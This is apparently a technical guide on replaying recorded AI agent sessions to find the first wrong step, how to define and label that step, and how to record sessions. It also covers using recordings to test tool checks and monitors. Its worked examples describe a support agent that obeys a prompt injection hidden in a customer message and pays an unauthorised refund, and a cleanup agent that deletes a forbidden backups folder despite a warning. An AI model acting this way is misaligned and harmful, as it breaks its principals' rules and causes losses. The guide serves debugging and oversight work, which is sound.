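# Replaying AI agent sessions to find the first wrong step, and simulating agents to test oversight

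## What trace replay is and what it is for

Trace replay is a method for investigating what an AI agent did. It rebuilds a recorded run up to a chosen step and, where that helps, lets the run continue differently from there. An AI agent here is a program that gives a language model a task and lets the model act through tools, such as a search, a database query, a shell command or a payment. Investigators use replay to look for the step at which a failed run first went wrong. Developers use it to check whether a safeguard would catch such a failure before anyone relies on it. The idea comes from debuggers for ordinary software, but it is harder to apply to agents, mainly because a language model's output can vary from one call to the next.

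### The agent loop and its trace

The program around the model is fairly simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin says a single user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

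Codex sends the whole conversation with every call, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before it. The prompt for a given step contains everything the model had to go on, so an investigator who has the stored prompt can see the situation in which the model chose. When a conversation grows too long, however, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the model works from this condensed version afterwards. A record of the original messages alone would then give a false picture of what the model had in front of it.

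A session is one run of an agent from start to finish, and a trace is the stored record of that session (papers also call it a trajectory, log or rollout). Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a trace contains, for each step, the model's reasoning, the response or action it proposed, the action the agent took and the result. They add that traces of agents that fix reported software problems often run past 40 steps. A long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of which are irrelevant to any given failure.

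When a conventional program meets a condition it cannot handle, it usually throws an exception, and the log then points somewhere near the fault. An agent can go badly wrong without any such signal. Every tool call may succeed, every message may be well formed, and the session may end normally with a summary of the wrong work. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step and adopts the wrong implementation, which nobody detects until the agent falls into an infinite loop. Ordinary software can also fail silently, and a corrupted value can travel a long way before anything breaks, but a developer can follow that value back through the code. In an agent's session, an early step affects a later one through the model's reading of a long text, and the trace does not record that link.

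### Which step went wrong?

A small example, which Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses to introduce the problem, shows how easily the wrong step gets the blame. A customer writes to a company's support agent. Inside the message is an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. (This is a prompt injection: text that reaches the model as material to process and that the model follows as if it were an order.) The agent then does four things:

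1. It looks up the order.
2. It decides to refund in full.
3. It calls the refund tool.
4. It writes the customer a polite confirmation.

The agent pays the refund at step 3, but Shah calls blaming that step a "category error", because the call only carries out what the agent decided at step 2. Blaming the confirmation would be worse still. The order lookup looks innocent, since a well-behaved agent would do the same with a genuine request, which leaves the decision at step 2. Shah proposes testing this rather than relying on a reading of the trace, by making the agent decide again at each step in turn and checking whether the refund still happens.

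The answer determines what to fix. If the refund call is the fault, the natural remedy is a limit in the refund tool. That might well have stopped this payment, but the agent would be just as likely to follow instructions hidden in customer messages, and the next message might ask for another customer's address.

The tool can still be a good place for a safeguard. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a replay tool and six recorded incidents, including an oversized refund. In all six, the remedy is a check inside the tool that caused the damage. The refund call may be the easiest place to stop an oversized refund, even though the failure probably began at an earlier step.

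The answer also depends partly on how the recorder divides the session into steps. In Bolin's account, a single model response can contain both reasoning and a tool call. If the recorder stores each response as one step, the decision and the refund call share an entry. "The refund call" would then identify the right entry, but only because that entry also contains the decision. The answer also depends on what "went wrong" means, which needs its own definition.

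### Four operations that vendors call "replay"

Suppose the company has the trace and wants to replay it. What happens next depends on whose software it bought.

Langfuse, a service that records language-model applications, uses "session replay" in its *Sessions* documentation to mean scrolling through a stored interaction without rerunning anything. In Temporal, a platform for long-running workflows, replay means running the program's code again from the beginning, using recorded results in place of its earlier calls to models, databases and outside services. Temporal does this to recover from crashes, but the same mechanism can return an agent's program to its state before a given step.

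LangChain's *Use time travel*, part of the documentation for the agent framework LangGraph, describes a replay that reruns only the steps after a saved checkpoint, with live model calls that may return different results. Trigger.dev's *Replaying*, from the documentation for a background-job platform, defines a replay as a new copy of the whole run with the same input, on the latest version of the code.

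The table applies the four operations to the refund session, with the decision at step 2 as the chosen step.

| Operation | What runs live | What happens in the refund session |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the trace | Nothing | The investigator reads the four steps |
| Replaying the prefix | The agent's own program, with recorded model and tool results | The program passes through the order lookup again and stops just before the decision |
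| Re-running from a branch point | Everything from the decision onwards | The model decides again, with the same message and the same order details in its prompt |
| Full rerun | Everything | The agent looks up the order afresh, and the order may now show as refunded |

The meaning of "replay" has changed even within one company. LangChain's older *Time Travel* page described replaying as reproducing the agent's past actions up to a specific step, while the current page warns that replay executes steps again. Helicone's *Replaying LLM Sessions*, from another logging service, fits none of the four rows. Its sample code edits each recorded model request and sends the requests one after another. The model generates new answers, but each request still contains the old conversation, so a changed answer does not affect later requests.

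The word "replay" is most useful when it refers only to the second row, which is rebuilding a prefix (all the steps before a chosen step) from recorded results. Replay stops and live running resumes at the branch point. The new steps after that point are a continuation, which requires the prefix to have been rebuilt faithfully.

A full rerun needs no replay machinery, but it reproduced failures less often than replay did in a 2026 study by Luan, Yu and colleagues. *Repair or Resample?* tested both methods on 536 failed web-task sessions of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share one task. Full reruns produced the same failure 67.97% of the time, while replaying the prefix and continuing live produced it 80.78% of the time. Full reruns reproduced 41.42% of the failures in all three attempts, compared with 52.43% for replay. Replay falls well short of 100% because the steps after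 the branch point still run live.

A rerun can reach the same failure through different steps, so these rates don't necessarily contradict Chawla and Koul's statement that running an agent again rarely reproduces the original sequence of steps. The tasks were also hard enough to produce 536 failures in 600 runs, so another failure was likely. If an agent follows a hidden instruction only once in fifty sessions, a rerun would be much less likely to reproduce the failure.

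If a team rewrites the agent's instructions, restarts the task and gets a good outcome, it cannot tell whether the new instructions helped or the model happened to take a different path. Holding the prefix (the steps before the change) fixed removes the random variation in those steps. The steps after the change can still vary, and only running the continuation repeatedly can average out that variation.

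### From the rr debugger to language models

Programmers had a version of this problem long before agents. Some Firefox tests failed only occasionally, on unchanged code, and the failures disappeared when developers tried to investigate them. O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues recount in *To Catch a Failure* that work on a tool called rr began at Mozilla to capture such failures. The principle behind rr, according to ACM Queue's *Research for Practice*, is that most of what a running program does depends entirely on its current state. A recorder can therefore store only the inputs that could have been different, such as the bytes that arrived over the network. Running the program again with those inputs recreates the rest.

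*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes record and replay as drawing a boundary around a computation. The tool records whatever is unpredictable inside the boundary and whatever crosses into it. For rr, the boundary lies between an application and the core of the operating system. Its recordings consist mainly of the results of system calls (the application's requests to the operating system) and the timing of interruptions. During replay, rr gives the application the recorded results instead of opening its files again, and the contents of memory are the same as in the original run, with few exceptions. A developer can then run the failure repeatedly, or run it backwards from the symptom towards the cause. On important workloads that did little in parallel, recording and replay each slowed the program by less than a factor of two.

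For an agent, the boundary is at model calls and tool calls instead of system calls, and the program around them runs again. Shah explicitly adopts this approach and treats the model call as the one input that no engineering can make predictable. Up to the branch point, replay works much as it does in rr. The model does not run, and the program receives the model's recorded output.

The analogy with rr weakens when the goal is to find the cause. In rr, the faulty computation normally lies inside the boundary, where a developer can stop it and inspect it. The support agent's faulty decision came from the model, which lies outside. Replay can reproduce the decision to refund exactly, but it doesn't show what produced it. Finding out whether the model could have decided otherwise requires calling it again, and the new output may differ even if the input is identical. This can happen even at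 temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice from the output. Shah attributes the variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way servers process requests in batches. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, add that commercial models can change while their version names stay the same. A single continuation is therefore weak evidence, and it is more useful to run many and measure how often the bad outcome occurs.

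An exact copy may be the wrong goal. *Debug Determinism* (2011), a paper on ordinary software, argued that debugging only requires reproducing an execution with the same failure and the same root cause. That standard suits agents because it doesn't matter if, for example, a confirmation message is worded differently in the replay. But it is hard to apply directly, because checking for the same root cause requires knowing the root cause, which the investigator is still trying to find.

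### Testing oversight with the same recordings

The trace of a past failure can also be used to test a safeguard that did not exist at the time. Chawla and Koul do this with a method they call cut-point replay, which returns recorded results for some calls and runs others live with new code. In one of their incidents, a trading agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock treats the dollar amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test feeds the model's recorded mistake to a new version of the trading tool, which blocks the order.

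The test depends on running the trading tool live. If the test returns the recorded result for that tool too, the sale appears whether or not the tool contains a check, because the tool's code never runs. To measure the difference, Chawla and Koul generated 192 small alterations of their six corrected tools. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and the tests with every result recorded detected none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. The other 31 changed details such as a status label, but the tool still blocked the action.

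This is evidence only that the mechanism works. Each incident has three steps, a script stands in for the model, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the checks and the tests together. The 110 undetectable alterations also suggest that one recording tests only one input, a limit that better engineering will not remove. A company that has recorded one refund fraud can test for that fraud, but to test for failures it has not yet had, it needs simulated tools and simulated agents. Recordings are useful for building these simulations because they show what real sessions look like.

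A check inside a tool is the simplest form of oversight. Recordings can also test a monitor, which is a separate system that watches an agent's steps and raises an alarm or pauses the session. The tester feeds it the refund session one step at a time and notes where the alarm comes. An alarm at step 2 leaves time to act, but one at step 4, though correct, is useless because the money has gone. To score a monitor on timing, the tester has to know where the session went wrong, so the findings from investigating one incident can be used to score monitors in later tests.

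For both uses, the trace must hold the model's actual input and output at each step and the full result of each tool call. The investigator gives the prefix back to the agent's model so that it can choose the next step again, and the tester gives the prefix to the monitor so that it sees what it would have seen during the original session. A trace that keeps only final answers, or shortened tool results, is of little use for either.

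### The order of work

A team has to decide what counts as the first wrong step before it can measure anything, and it has to start recording before the failure it will want to study. Next, it needs to be able to replay a session to a chosen step, since every later test relies on this. Kang, Cha and Weon (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, point out that the work of rewinding, editing and re-running a session grows in proportion to the number of events under suspicion. In a trace of several hundred steps, a person or a model therefore reads first and proposes a few candidate steps, and the team tests them by continuing the session from each one. A team that can do this for one session is ready to investigate a real incident. It can then use its recordings for simulated deployments and for tests of the monitors it intends to rely on.

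## Decide what counts as the first wrong step

Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent's instructions forbid it to delete anything from the backups folder. The session goes like this:

1. The agent reads its instructions and checks how full the disk is.
2. It plans to delete the largest folders that nobody has opened for three months, with no exception for backups.
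3. It lists the folders by size.
4. It writes a deletion list, which includes the backups folder.
5. It adds up how much space the deletions would free.
6. It rehearses the deletion, sees a warning that one folder holds backups, and decides to carry on.
7. It deletes the folders.
8. It reports that the disk now has enough free space.

Investigators who agree on all of these facts can still name different steps as the first wrong one, because they use different definitions. Depending on the definition, the answer is step 2, which contains the bad plan; step 4, where the backups folder first appears by name; step 6, where the agent has its last real chance to turn back; or step 7, where it takes the forbidden action.

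Whether a session failed depends on the outcome function, the rule or grader that scores a finished session as good or bad. If it checks only free disk space, this session counts as a success. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents by more than their final answers, notes that an agent can reach a correct state by an unsafe path. The outcome function here should therefore also check that the backups still exist.

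### Four definitions

Several later papers have adopted the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed for multi-agent systems in which one agent acts at each step. Call the session τ, and let *Z*(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*. Replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". The mistake is a decisive error if this altered session, τ^(i,t), succeeds:

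$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \text{ if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A session may contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues collect them in a set and choose the earliest:

$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : \Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1\}, \qquad (i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

In the disk session, the formula gives step 2. If the plan had exempted backups and the agent had then followed it correctly, the agent would have freed space from other folders.

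The point of commitment, which Shah proposes, doesn't require anyone to say what the correct action was. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps before *k* stay fixed and the agent decides again at step *k*, then carries on live. Since the original session ended badly, the effect of deciding again is 1 − *p*ₖ. The point of commitment is the latest step at which that effect is measurable:

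$$k^* = \max\{k : 1 - p_k \text{ is distinguishable from } 0\}$$

Suppose deciding again at step 2 saves the backups in seven continuations out of ten, at step 6 in four out of ten, and at step 7 in none. The point of commitment is then step 6, the latest step at which deciding again still helps. Shah uses the latest step because the size of the effect can mislead. Listing folders at step 3 is harmless, but deciding again there would also save some sessions because the agent then gets fresh chances at steps 4 and 6. An investigator has to estimate *p*ₖ from repeated continuations, so a small sample could miss that deciding again at step 7 occasionally saves the backups.

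A breach is simpler to define. It is the first step at which the agent does something forbidden by its instructions or another rule in force at the time. You can identify it without imagining a different session, even if the session didn't fail. The step depends on how the rule is worded. A rule against deleting backups puts the breach at step 7, while a rule against even proposing to delete them without asking would put it at step 4.

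Under the remaining definition, the first wrong step is the earliest one that a person could act on. Luan and colleagues used this definition to label the 536 failed sessions in their SymFail dataset. Their annotators looked for the earliest step where the trace shows a correctable error and the recorded events lead from that error to the failure. In the disk session, this is probably step 4, where the backups folder appears on the list. An annotator who checked the plan closely against the instructions could argue for step 2.

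The SymFail guide also lets an annotator choose a step that wasn't a decision by the agent, such as a tool's result, if that result was an error that nobody handled and that determined how the rest of the session went.

| Definition | Step in the disk session | What an investigator needs in order to name it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | 2 | A standard for mistakes, and a judgement about what would have happened without this one | Repairing the agent |
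| Earliest step a person could act on | 4, arguably 2 | Evidence in the trace and a link to the failure | Choosing where to try a repair |
| Point of commitment | 6 | The outcomes of repeated continuations | Prevention, especially timing a monitor |
| First breach | 7 | The rules in force at the time | Accountability |

### Repair, prevention and accountability

A team that wants to repair the agent should care most about step 2. As with the refund, a safeguard at a later step could have prevented this loss, but the agent would keep making dangerous plans.

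The earliest error can be hard to correct, though. The plan at step 2 to delete old, large folders looks sensible to anyone who has forgotten the rule about backups, and an investigator may not know what to change in it. The list at step 4 gives the investigator something definite to correct. So it makes sense to correct the list first and then test whether a better plan at step 2 makes that correction unnecessary.

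For prevention, the useful step is the last one at which the agent might still be persuaded not to delete anything. A monitor that works by making the agent reconsider has to raise its alarm by step 6. A check inside the deletion tool can still refuse the command at step 7, whatever the agent has decided. The point of commitment describes what the agent would do if it chose again, so it sets a deadline only for safeguards that depend on the agent's choice.

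The point of commitment is also not necessarily a mistake. Suppose an agent picks one of two reputable websites, and that site turns out to be out of date. Choosing again would often change the outcome, so this step could be the point of commitment even though the agent chose reasonably.

For accountability, the breach is the right step to look for. An investigator can check a recorded action against a rule that existed before the session, without guessing what would have happened otherwise. This approach also covers near misses. If the deletion at step 7 had failed because the agent lacked permission, the backups would have survived and the outcome function might score the session as good. The decisive-error formula applies only to failed sessions, so it would then identify no error, but the attempted deletion would still be on record.

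However, identifying a breach does little to explain its origin. *AgentAtlas* proposes separate labels for the source of an error, such as a missed constraint or a misread observation, and for its impact, such as an unsafe side effect or a privacy leak. These labels would suit an incident report on the disk session, where the agent missed the constraint five steps before the damage. The report's writer would still have to find out who gave the agent permission to delete backups, and that may not be in the trace.

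### A decisive error has to be an error

If every step were eligible, the decisive-error formula would return the first step of any session whose task was possible to begin with. In step 3, for example, the agent lists the folders, which is harmless. If we replace that with another harmless action, such as listing them by date, and the agent behaves correctly from then on, it leaves the backups folder off its deletion list and the session succeeds. The same is true of step 1.

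Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying the formula only to actions that someone has already judged to be mistakes. The restriction is sensible, but the formula then depends on a separate standard for what counts as a mistake, which it does not provide.

Restricting the formula to mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent made a mistake at step 1 by mistyping a command, then saw an error message and typed it correctly. If an investigator corrects the typing error and also makes every later action correct, the session succeeds, so the formula returns the typing error as the cause of the lost backups. Read literally, the formula returns the first mistake of any kind, as long as the task was still achievable at that point.

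Zhang and colleagues must mean something narrower, because they say that not every mistake leads to failure. One could correct a mistake and change only the later actions that follow from it. Correcting the typing error would then leave the bad plan in place, and the session would still fail, so the typing error would not be decisive. But suppose the agent had also deleted a customer's files through a separate misunderstanding. Correcting only the plan or only the deletion would leave the other, so a session with two mistakes that are each enough to cause failure would have no decisive error. When a failure needs two mistakes together, correcting either one prevents it. Both are then decisive, and the earlier one gets the blame that Shah would divide between them.

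*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also looks for the earliest decisive error. It lets the rest of the session "unfold correctly" after the correction, a phrase with the same ambiguity.

Other papers give annotators more to go on:

- *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has annotators mark each step correct or incorrect without regard to the outcome. The first mistake is the earliest incorrect step, and a session can contain one and still succeed if a later step makes up for it.
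- In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators mark every failure in the trace before they choose the critical one, which is the earliest in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. The typing error is on their list but cannot be critical.
- *CodeTracer* (2026) works backwards. The annotator starts from the failing test, asks which earlier decision led to it, and repeats the question until no earlier error bears on the failure.

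Working backwards seems to me the most useful of these habits because it makes the annotator connect the early mistake to the damage. The risk is that an annotator who knows how the session ended will more easily see a mistake in a step that looked reasonable at the time.

"Does not recover" also needs care. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that it calls errors "unrecoverable" only because nobody observed the agent recovering from them. The agent might recover in another continuation from the same step, and only re-running can show whether it could.

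Exploration also makes the first wrong step hard to define. An agent that tries a search, gets nothing and tries a different one has arguably done its job. For this reason, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) does not mark a first attempt as an error. Similarly, the SymFail guide counts repetition as a fault only after the trace has shown that the current plan cannot succeed, so one justified retry is allowed. Luan and colleagues justify this rule by the annotators' poor agreement on which sessions had the fault. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

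### How well people agree

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset, which many later papers use to test automatic failure attribution. It holds 184 failure logs. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams of agents and have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and the longest has 130 steps.

Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per log. This included visiting the websites an agent had browsed to see whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. The experts marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain and discussed these until everyone agreed. Each expert then reviewed another's labels to check that they had applied the same standards.

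*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the experts voted on only the labels marked uncertain, they disagreed in about 20% of cases on average. The experts had divided the logs among themselves in the first round, so most logs had only one independent reader. The 20% figure therefore doesn't measure how often two people would name the same step without consulting each other.

The annotation guideline also differs from the formula. Annotators first chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. Suppose a planning agent makes a modest but decisive error at step 2 and a browsing agent makes a worse one at step 9. The formula returns step 2, but annotators following the guideline would choose step 9. Annotators also had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, so every log got a label.

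Ma and colleagues went back to 29 of the Magentic-One logs, all from attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. They judged the label uncertain in 14 of them, for three reasons that sometimes overlap:

- In nine logs, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors.
- In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.
- In five, two agents had contributed to the error and it was unclear which to blame.

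One log has two of these problems. The agents were searching a NASA picture archive and made four attempts. The official label is step 32, in the first attempt, when the browsing agent failed to scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed. In the second attempt, they tried the site's calendar instead. The coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. An investigator could defend a label in either attempt, and could blame either agent in the second.

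In principle, a rule to choose the earliest error would determine which step to label in the nine logs with several attempts. But the label would fall on an error in the first attempt even if the agents had abandoned that attempt and started again. The existing labels don't consistently follow such a rule. In another of the logs, the label is at step 51, in the second attempt, although Ma and colleagues note a possible error at step 24, where an agent didn't unzip a file as instructed.

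Ma and colleagues reviewed only 29 logs from one system, and they were developing a method that does without such labels, so they had some interest in finding them unreliable. Their case notes are specific enough to check, though. In five of the 15 logs whose labels they accepted, the labelled step is an error from the model provider's content filter. The label may well be right, but a better decision by the agent at that step would not have fixed anything. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* excludes sessions that fail because of infrastructure errors, and a team sorting its own failures should probably put them in a separate category.

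In other studies, agreement depended on what annotators were asked. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two annotators judged each step on its own. Their kappa was 0.77 on whether a session contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators looked for the decisive step in multi-agent failures. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

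Experts agreed far less in the benchmark from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement comes from the study's design, because the experts received no guidance on what a correct approach would look like. One expert might expect an agent to search the web before writing code while another accepts either order, so they would find different mistakes.

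### What SymFail's question does to agreement

SymFail has the highest raw agreement of these datasets, but it differs from Who&When in several ways. Luan and colleagues began with 200 web tasks, taking 33 from AssistantBench and the first 167 from WebArena-Verified Hard in its published order. Of these tasks, 72 retrieve information, 70 change something on a website, 25 navigate to a page and 33 answer a question from the web. They ran each task once on each of three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, using the same underlying model throughout. The benchmarks' own graders passed 64 of the 600 sessions, leaving 171 failures from AG2, 184 from CrewAI and 181 from Magentic-One.

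Three annotators practised on examples with known labels, then independently labelled every failed session. All three chose the same step in 396 of the 536 sessions (73.88%), and at least two agreed in 514 (95.90%). A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and made the final decision, and could overrule the other three.

The question annotators were asked probably explains some of this agreement. To find a decisive error, an annotator has to imagine a corrected session and judge whether it would have succeeded. The Who&When guideline also has annotators rank mistakes by seriousness, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective. SymFail instead asks for the earliest error that the trace supports, and two annotators can agree on that even if they disagree about which error mattered most.

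But a step can be the right answer to SymFail's question even if correcting it would not have saved the session, and Luan and colleagues don't present their labels as unique root causes. If a misunderstanding left no mark on the trace, all three annotators would miss it and might agree on its first visible consequence instead. High agreement shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but finding out whether the chosen step caused the failure requires re-running the session.

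Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. In 381 of the 536 sessions, about 71%, only two or three recorded events come before the labelled step. Labels therefore cluster near the beginning, and two annotators who both tend to choose early steps would often agree. If only two steps in a session were plausible, three people choosing between them at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and at least two of them would always agree. The 95.90% therefore deserves much less weight than the 73.88%. Luan and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure for the step, because each session has its own set of steps and Fleiss' kappa needs a common set of options.

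Annotators also agree less often when they have to label the kind of failure. A complete SymFail label consists of every applicable category, a main category, the step and the type of step. All three annotators gave the same complete label in only 210 sessions (39.18%), and the fourth annotator changed 23 of those. In 100 sessions, the final label did not fully match any of the three original proposals. People seem to agree more easily on where a failure occurred than on what kind it was.

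### One step or several

Ma and colleagues call single-step attribution "often ill-posed", mainly because several different interventions can each repair the same failed session, and then no single step is the right answer. They divide a session into its separate attempts and propose a candidate step for each. In and colleagues keep every step that at least one expert marked and rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so that a developer starts with the least disputed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* excludes "diffuse" failures, which have no single decisive mistake, from its analysis of first mistakes.

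The reasons for choosing a single step are mostly practical. A developer has to change something specific, and replay has to stop at a particular point. *TRAJDEBUG* looks for one critical step to separate the origin of a failure from its consequences, which can easily outnumber it in a long trace. In the disk session, a list that treated steps 2, 4, 6 and 7 as equally important would be accurate but not much help to a developer with limited time. Researchers can also score an automatic method as right or wrong against a single label, though a doubtful label makes the score unreliable.

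I think Ma and colleagues are right about what a label can establish, but I agree with their opponents that a single step is a reasonable place to start testing, so long as nobody reports it as the cause before the test. For an investigation, a short ranked list is better, because if correcting one step doesn't work, the investigator can go straight to the next candidate.

A team that labels its own failures should write down the outcome function and its standard for mistakes before anyone opens a trace. Annotators can then mark every mistake they find, as in *AgentRx*, and choose among them later according to the purpose, so the same marks can serve both a repair and an accountability review. At least two people should label a sample of sessions independently, and the team should count their disagreements before discussing them. The form should also include a "no single step" option, because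 annotators who are required to name a step will do so even when no single step caused the failure.

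## Record a session so that it can be replayed

A team can revise its definition of the first wrong step after an incident, but it can't recover data it didn't record. The recorder therefore has to run on every session, since nobody knows in advance which one the team will need to replay. It also has to store more than a human reader needs. Someone reading the refund session could guess roughly what the order lookup returned, but a program replaying the session needs the exact text.

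### What the record must contain

| Item | What the team loses without it |
|---|---|
| Full input of every model call | It cannot put the model back in the situation in which it chose |
| Full output of every model call | Replay has nothing to return in the model's place |
| Model version and sampling settings | A different outcome may simply come from a different model |
| Tool definitions | Nobody can tell which actions were open to the model, or how its instructions described them |
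| Tool arguments and results | Replay has to call the tools again, with real effects and possibly new answers |
| Order of events, including scheduling among several agents | An agent may receive the right messages in the wrong order |
| Starting state, code and configuration | The program may take another path before it reaches the branch point |
| State of files, databases and web pages | The continuation runs in surroundings that don't match the prefix |

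The exact model version is hard to determine when a provider hosts the model. Luan and colleagues requested `deepseek-v4-flash` at temperature zero, but their records don't confirm which provider answered or which revision it was running. A recorder should at least store both the model name the program requested and the name returned with the response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a replay method for agents that use tools, recommends storing both the requested sampling settings and those actually sent to the provider. Shah notes that some current models may not accept a temperature. The record should then leave that field blank, because a zero would suggest a setting that never applied.

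Some providers don't return the model's full reasoning. The program may receive only a summary, or an encrypted block that it has to send back with the next request. The recorder should store whatever arrives, even a block that nobody at the company can read. Without the block, a continuation from step 2 would start with less information than the model had originally. Summaries should be read cautiously because they can be incomplete. In the refund session, a summary might mention the customer's complaint but leave out the hidden instruction that the model was following.

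Tools can depend on things that aren't in their arguments, such as the date. Suppose the refund tool accepts requests only within 30 days of purchase. If the team tests a new safeguard two months later by running that tool live, the tool refuses the refund because of the date, and the safeguard appears to work. Chawla and Koul list clocks and databases as exceptions to faithful replay for this reason. Their recorder, Chronicle, stores each call's inputs and outputs, but not the other data the tool reads during the call. The simplest remedy is to make the date an explicit argument, so that Chronicle records it.

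### SymTrace's replay bundle

Luan and colleagues built a recorder called SymTrace for their study of failed web tasks. It lets every model call and tool call go ahead as usual and copies the request and the result. At the end it combines these copies with whatever it needs to restart the agents. The resulting bundle has six parts:

$$S = \langle T, s_0, c, G, O, R \rangle$$

- *T* is the task.
- *s*₀ is the starting state, so far as SymTrace represents it.
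- *c* is the configuration of the running system.
- *G* is a graph of events. An arrow joins two events if the later one depended on the earlier one for data or control. If the agents repeat a loop, each repetition gets its own events.
- *O* is the order in which the events actually happened.
- *R* is the list of boundary records, one for each model call or tool call. A model record holds the prompt and messages in order, the model settings, the tool definitions, the expected response format and the response. A tool record holds the tool's name, its arguments, the result and details of the execution.

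When a single agent works one step at a time, *G* and *O* contain nearly the same information, but they differ when agents work in parallel. If one agent looks up the order while another checks the customer's refund history, *G* allows either to finish first. A third agent that reads both results might decide differently depending on which came first, so SymTrace needs *O* to determine which finished first in this session.

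A bundle for the refund session could look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task *T* | Answer this customer, with the full message, including the hidden instruction |
| Starting state *s*₀ | No earlier conversation; order 4417 paid and not refunded |
| Configuration *c* | Version of the agent program, its instructions, the model's name and settings, the two tools |
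| Graph *G* | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, with further arrows to each model call from every earlier call, because its prompt contains them |
| Order *O* | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Records *R* | The five calls in the next table |

| Call | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Instructions, tool definitions, customer's message | Request to look up order 4417 |
| 2. Order lookup | Order 4417 | Paid, $80, delivered |
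| 3. Model | Everything in call 1, plus the lookup and its result | Request to refund $80 |
| 4. Refund tool | Order 4417, $80 | Refund accepted |
| 5. Model | Everything in call 3, plus the refund and its result | Confirmation to the customer |

Real records would hold the exact text instead of descriptions. The session's four steps become five calls because the order lookup took two, one to the model to generate the request and one to the tool to run it. The decision to refund is call 3, so replaying up to it means restarting the agent and giving it the stored results of calls 1 and 2.

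Luan and colleagues set two conditions that a team should check when installing a recorder. The record must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agents' state. The program that runs between model and tool calls must also behave the same way whenever it gets the same results. For example, a program that shuffles its search results at random breaks the second condition unless the recorder stores the shuffled order.

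### Recording calls or saving the environment

The bundle records what the agent sent and received. The alternative is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the environment's files, databases and perhaps the running machine's memory.

Recording a call takes little time or storage. In Chawla and Koul's tests, Chronicle added a median of 23 microseconds to each call and at most 1.44 KB of storage. They also timed calls to a small model on a laptop. The 50 calls with recording on averaged 3,136 milliseconds and the 50 with it off averaged 3,045, a difference well within the normal variation. The added time should be fairly similar for larger agents, although the tests measured recording to memory and not to a disk or a remote server. The storage figure won't carry over to larger agents because it comes from three-step sessions with short messages.

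In a longer session, most of the recorded text is repeated, because an agent like Codex sends the whole conversation with every call. If a session has 40 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens, the last prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but all 40 prompts together come to about two million tokens, which is still only about 8 MB of plain text. A recorder can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and listing which messages went into each call. The list also has to show when the program replaced old messages with a condensed version.

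A recorded result doesn't repeat the action behind it, and this is the main weakness of recording calls. In the disk session, the agent writes a deletion list at step 4. Suppose that list is a file. When the team replays the session up to step 6, the program receives the recorded message that the file was written, but the file isn't there. If the agent then runs live and opens its list, it gets an error that it never met in the original session. Luan and colleagues give three situations in which a continuation is safe:

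- The prefix contains no lasting change that the later steps need.
- The team can reset the environment and safely make the change again.
- A checkpoint of the affected service restores the change.

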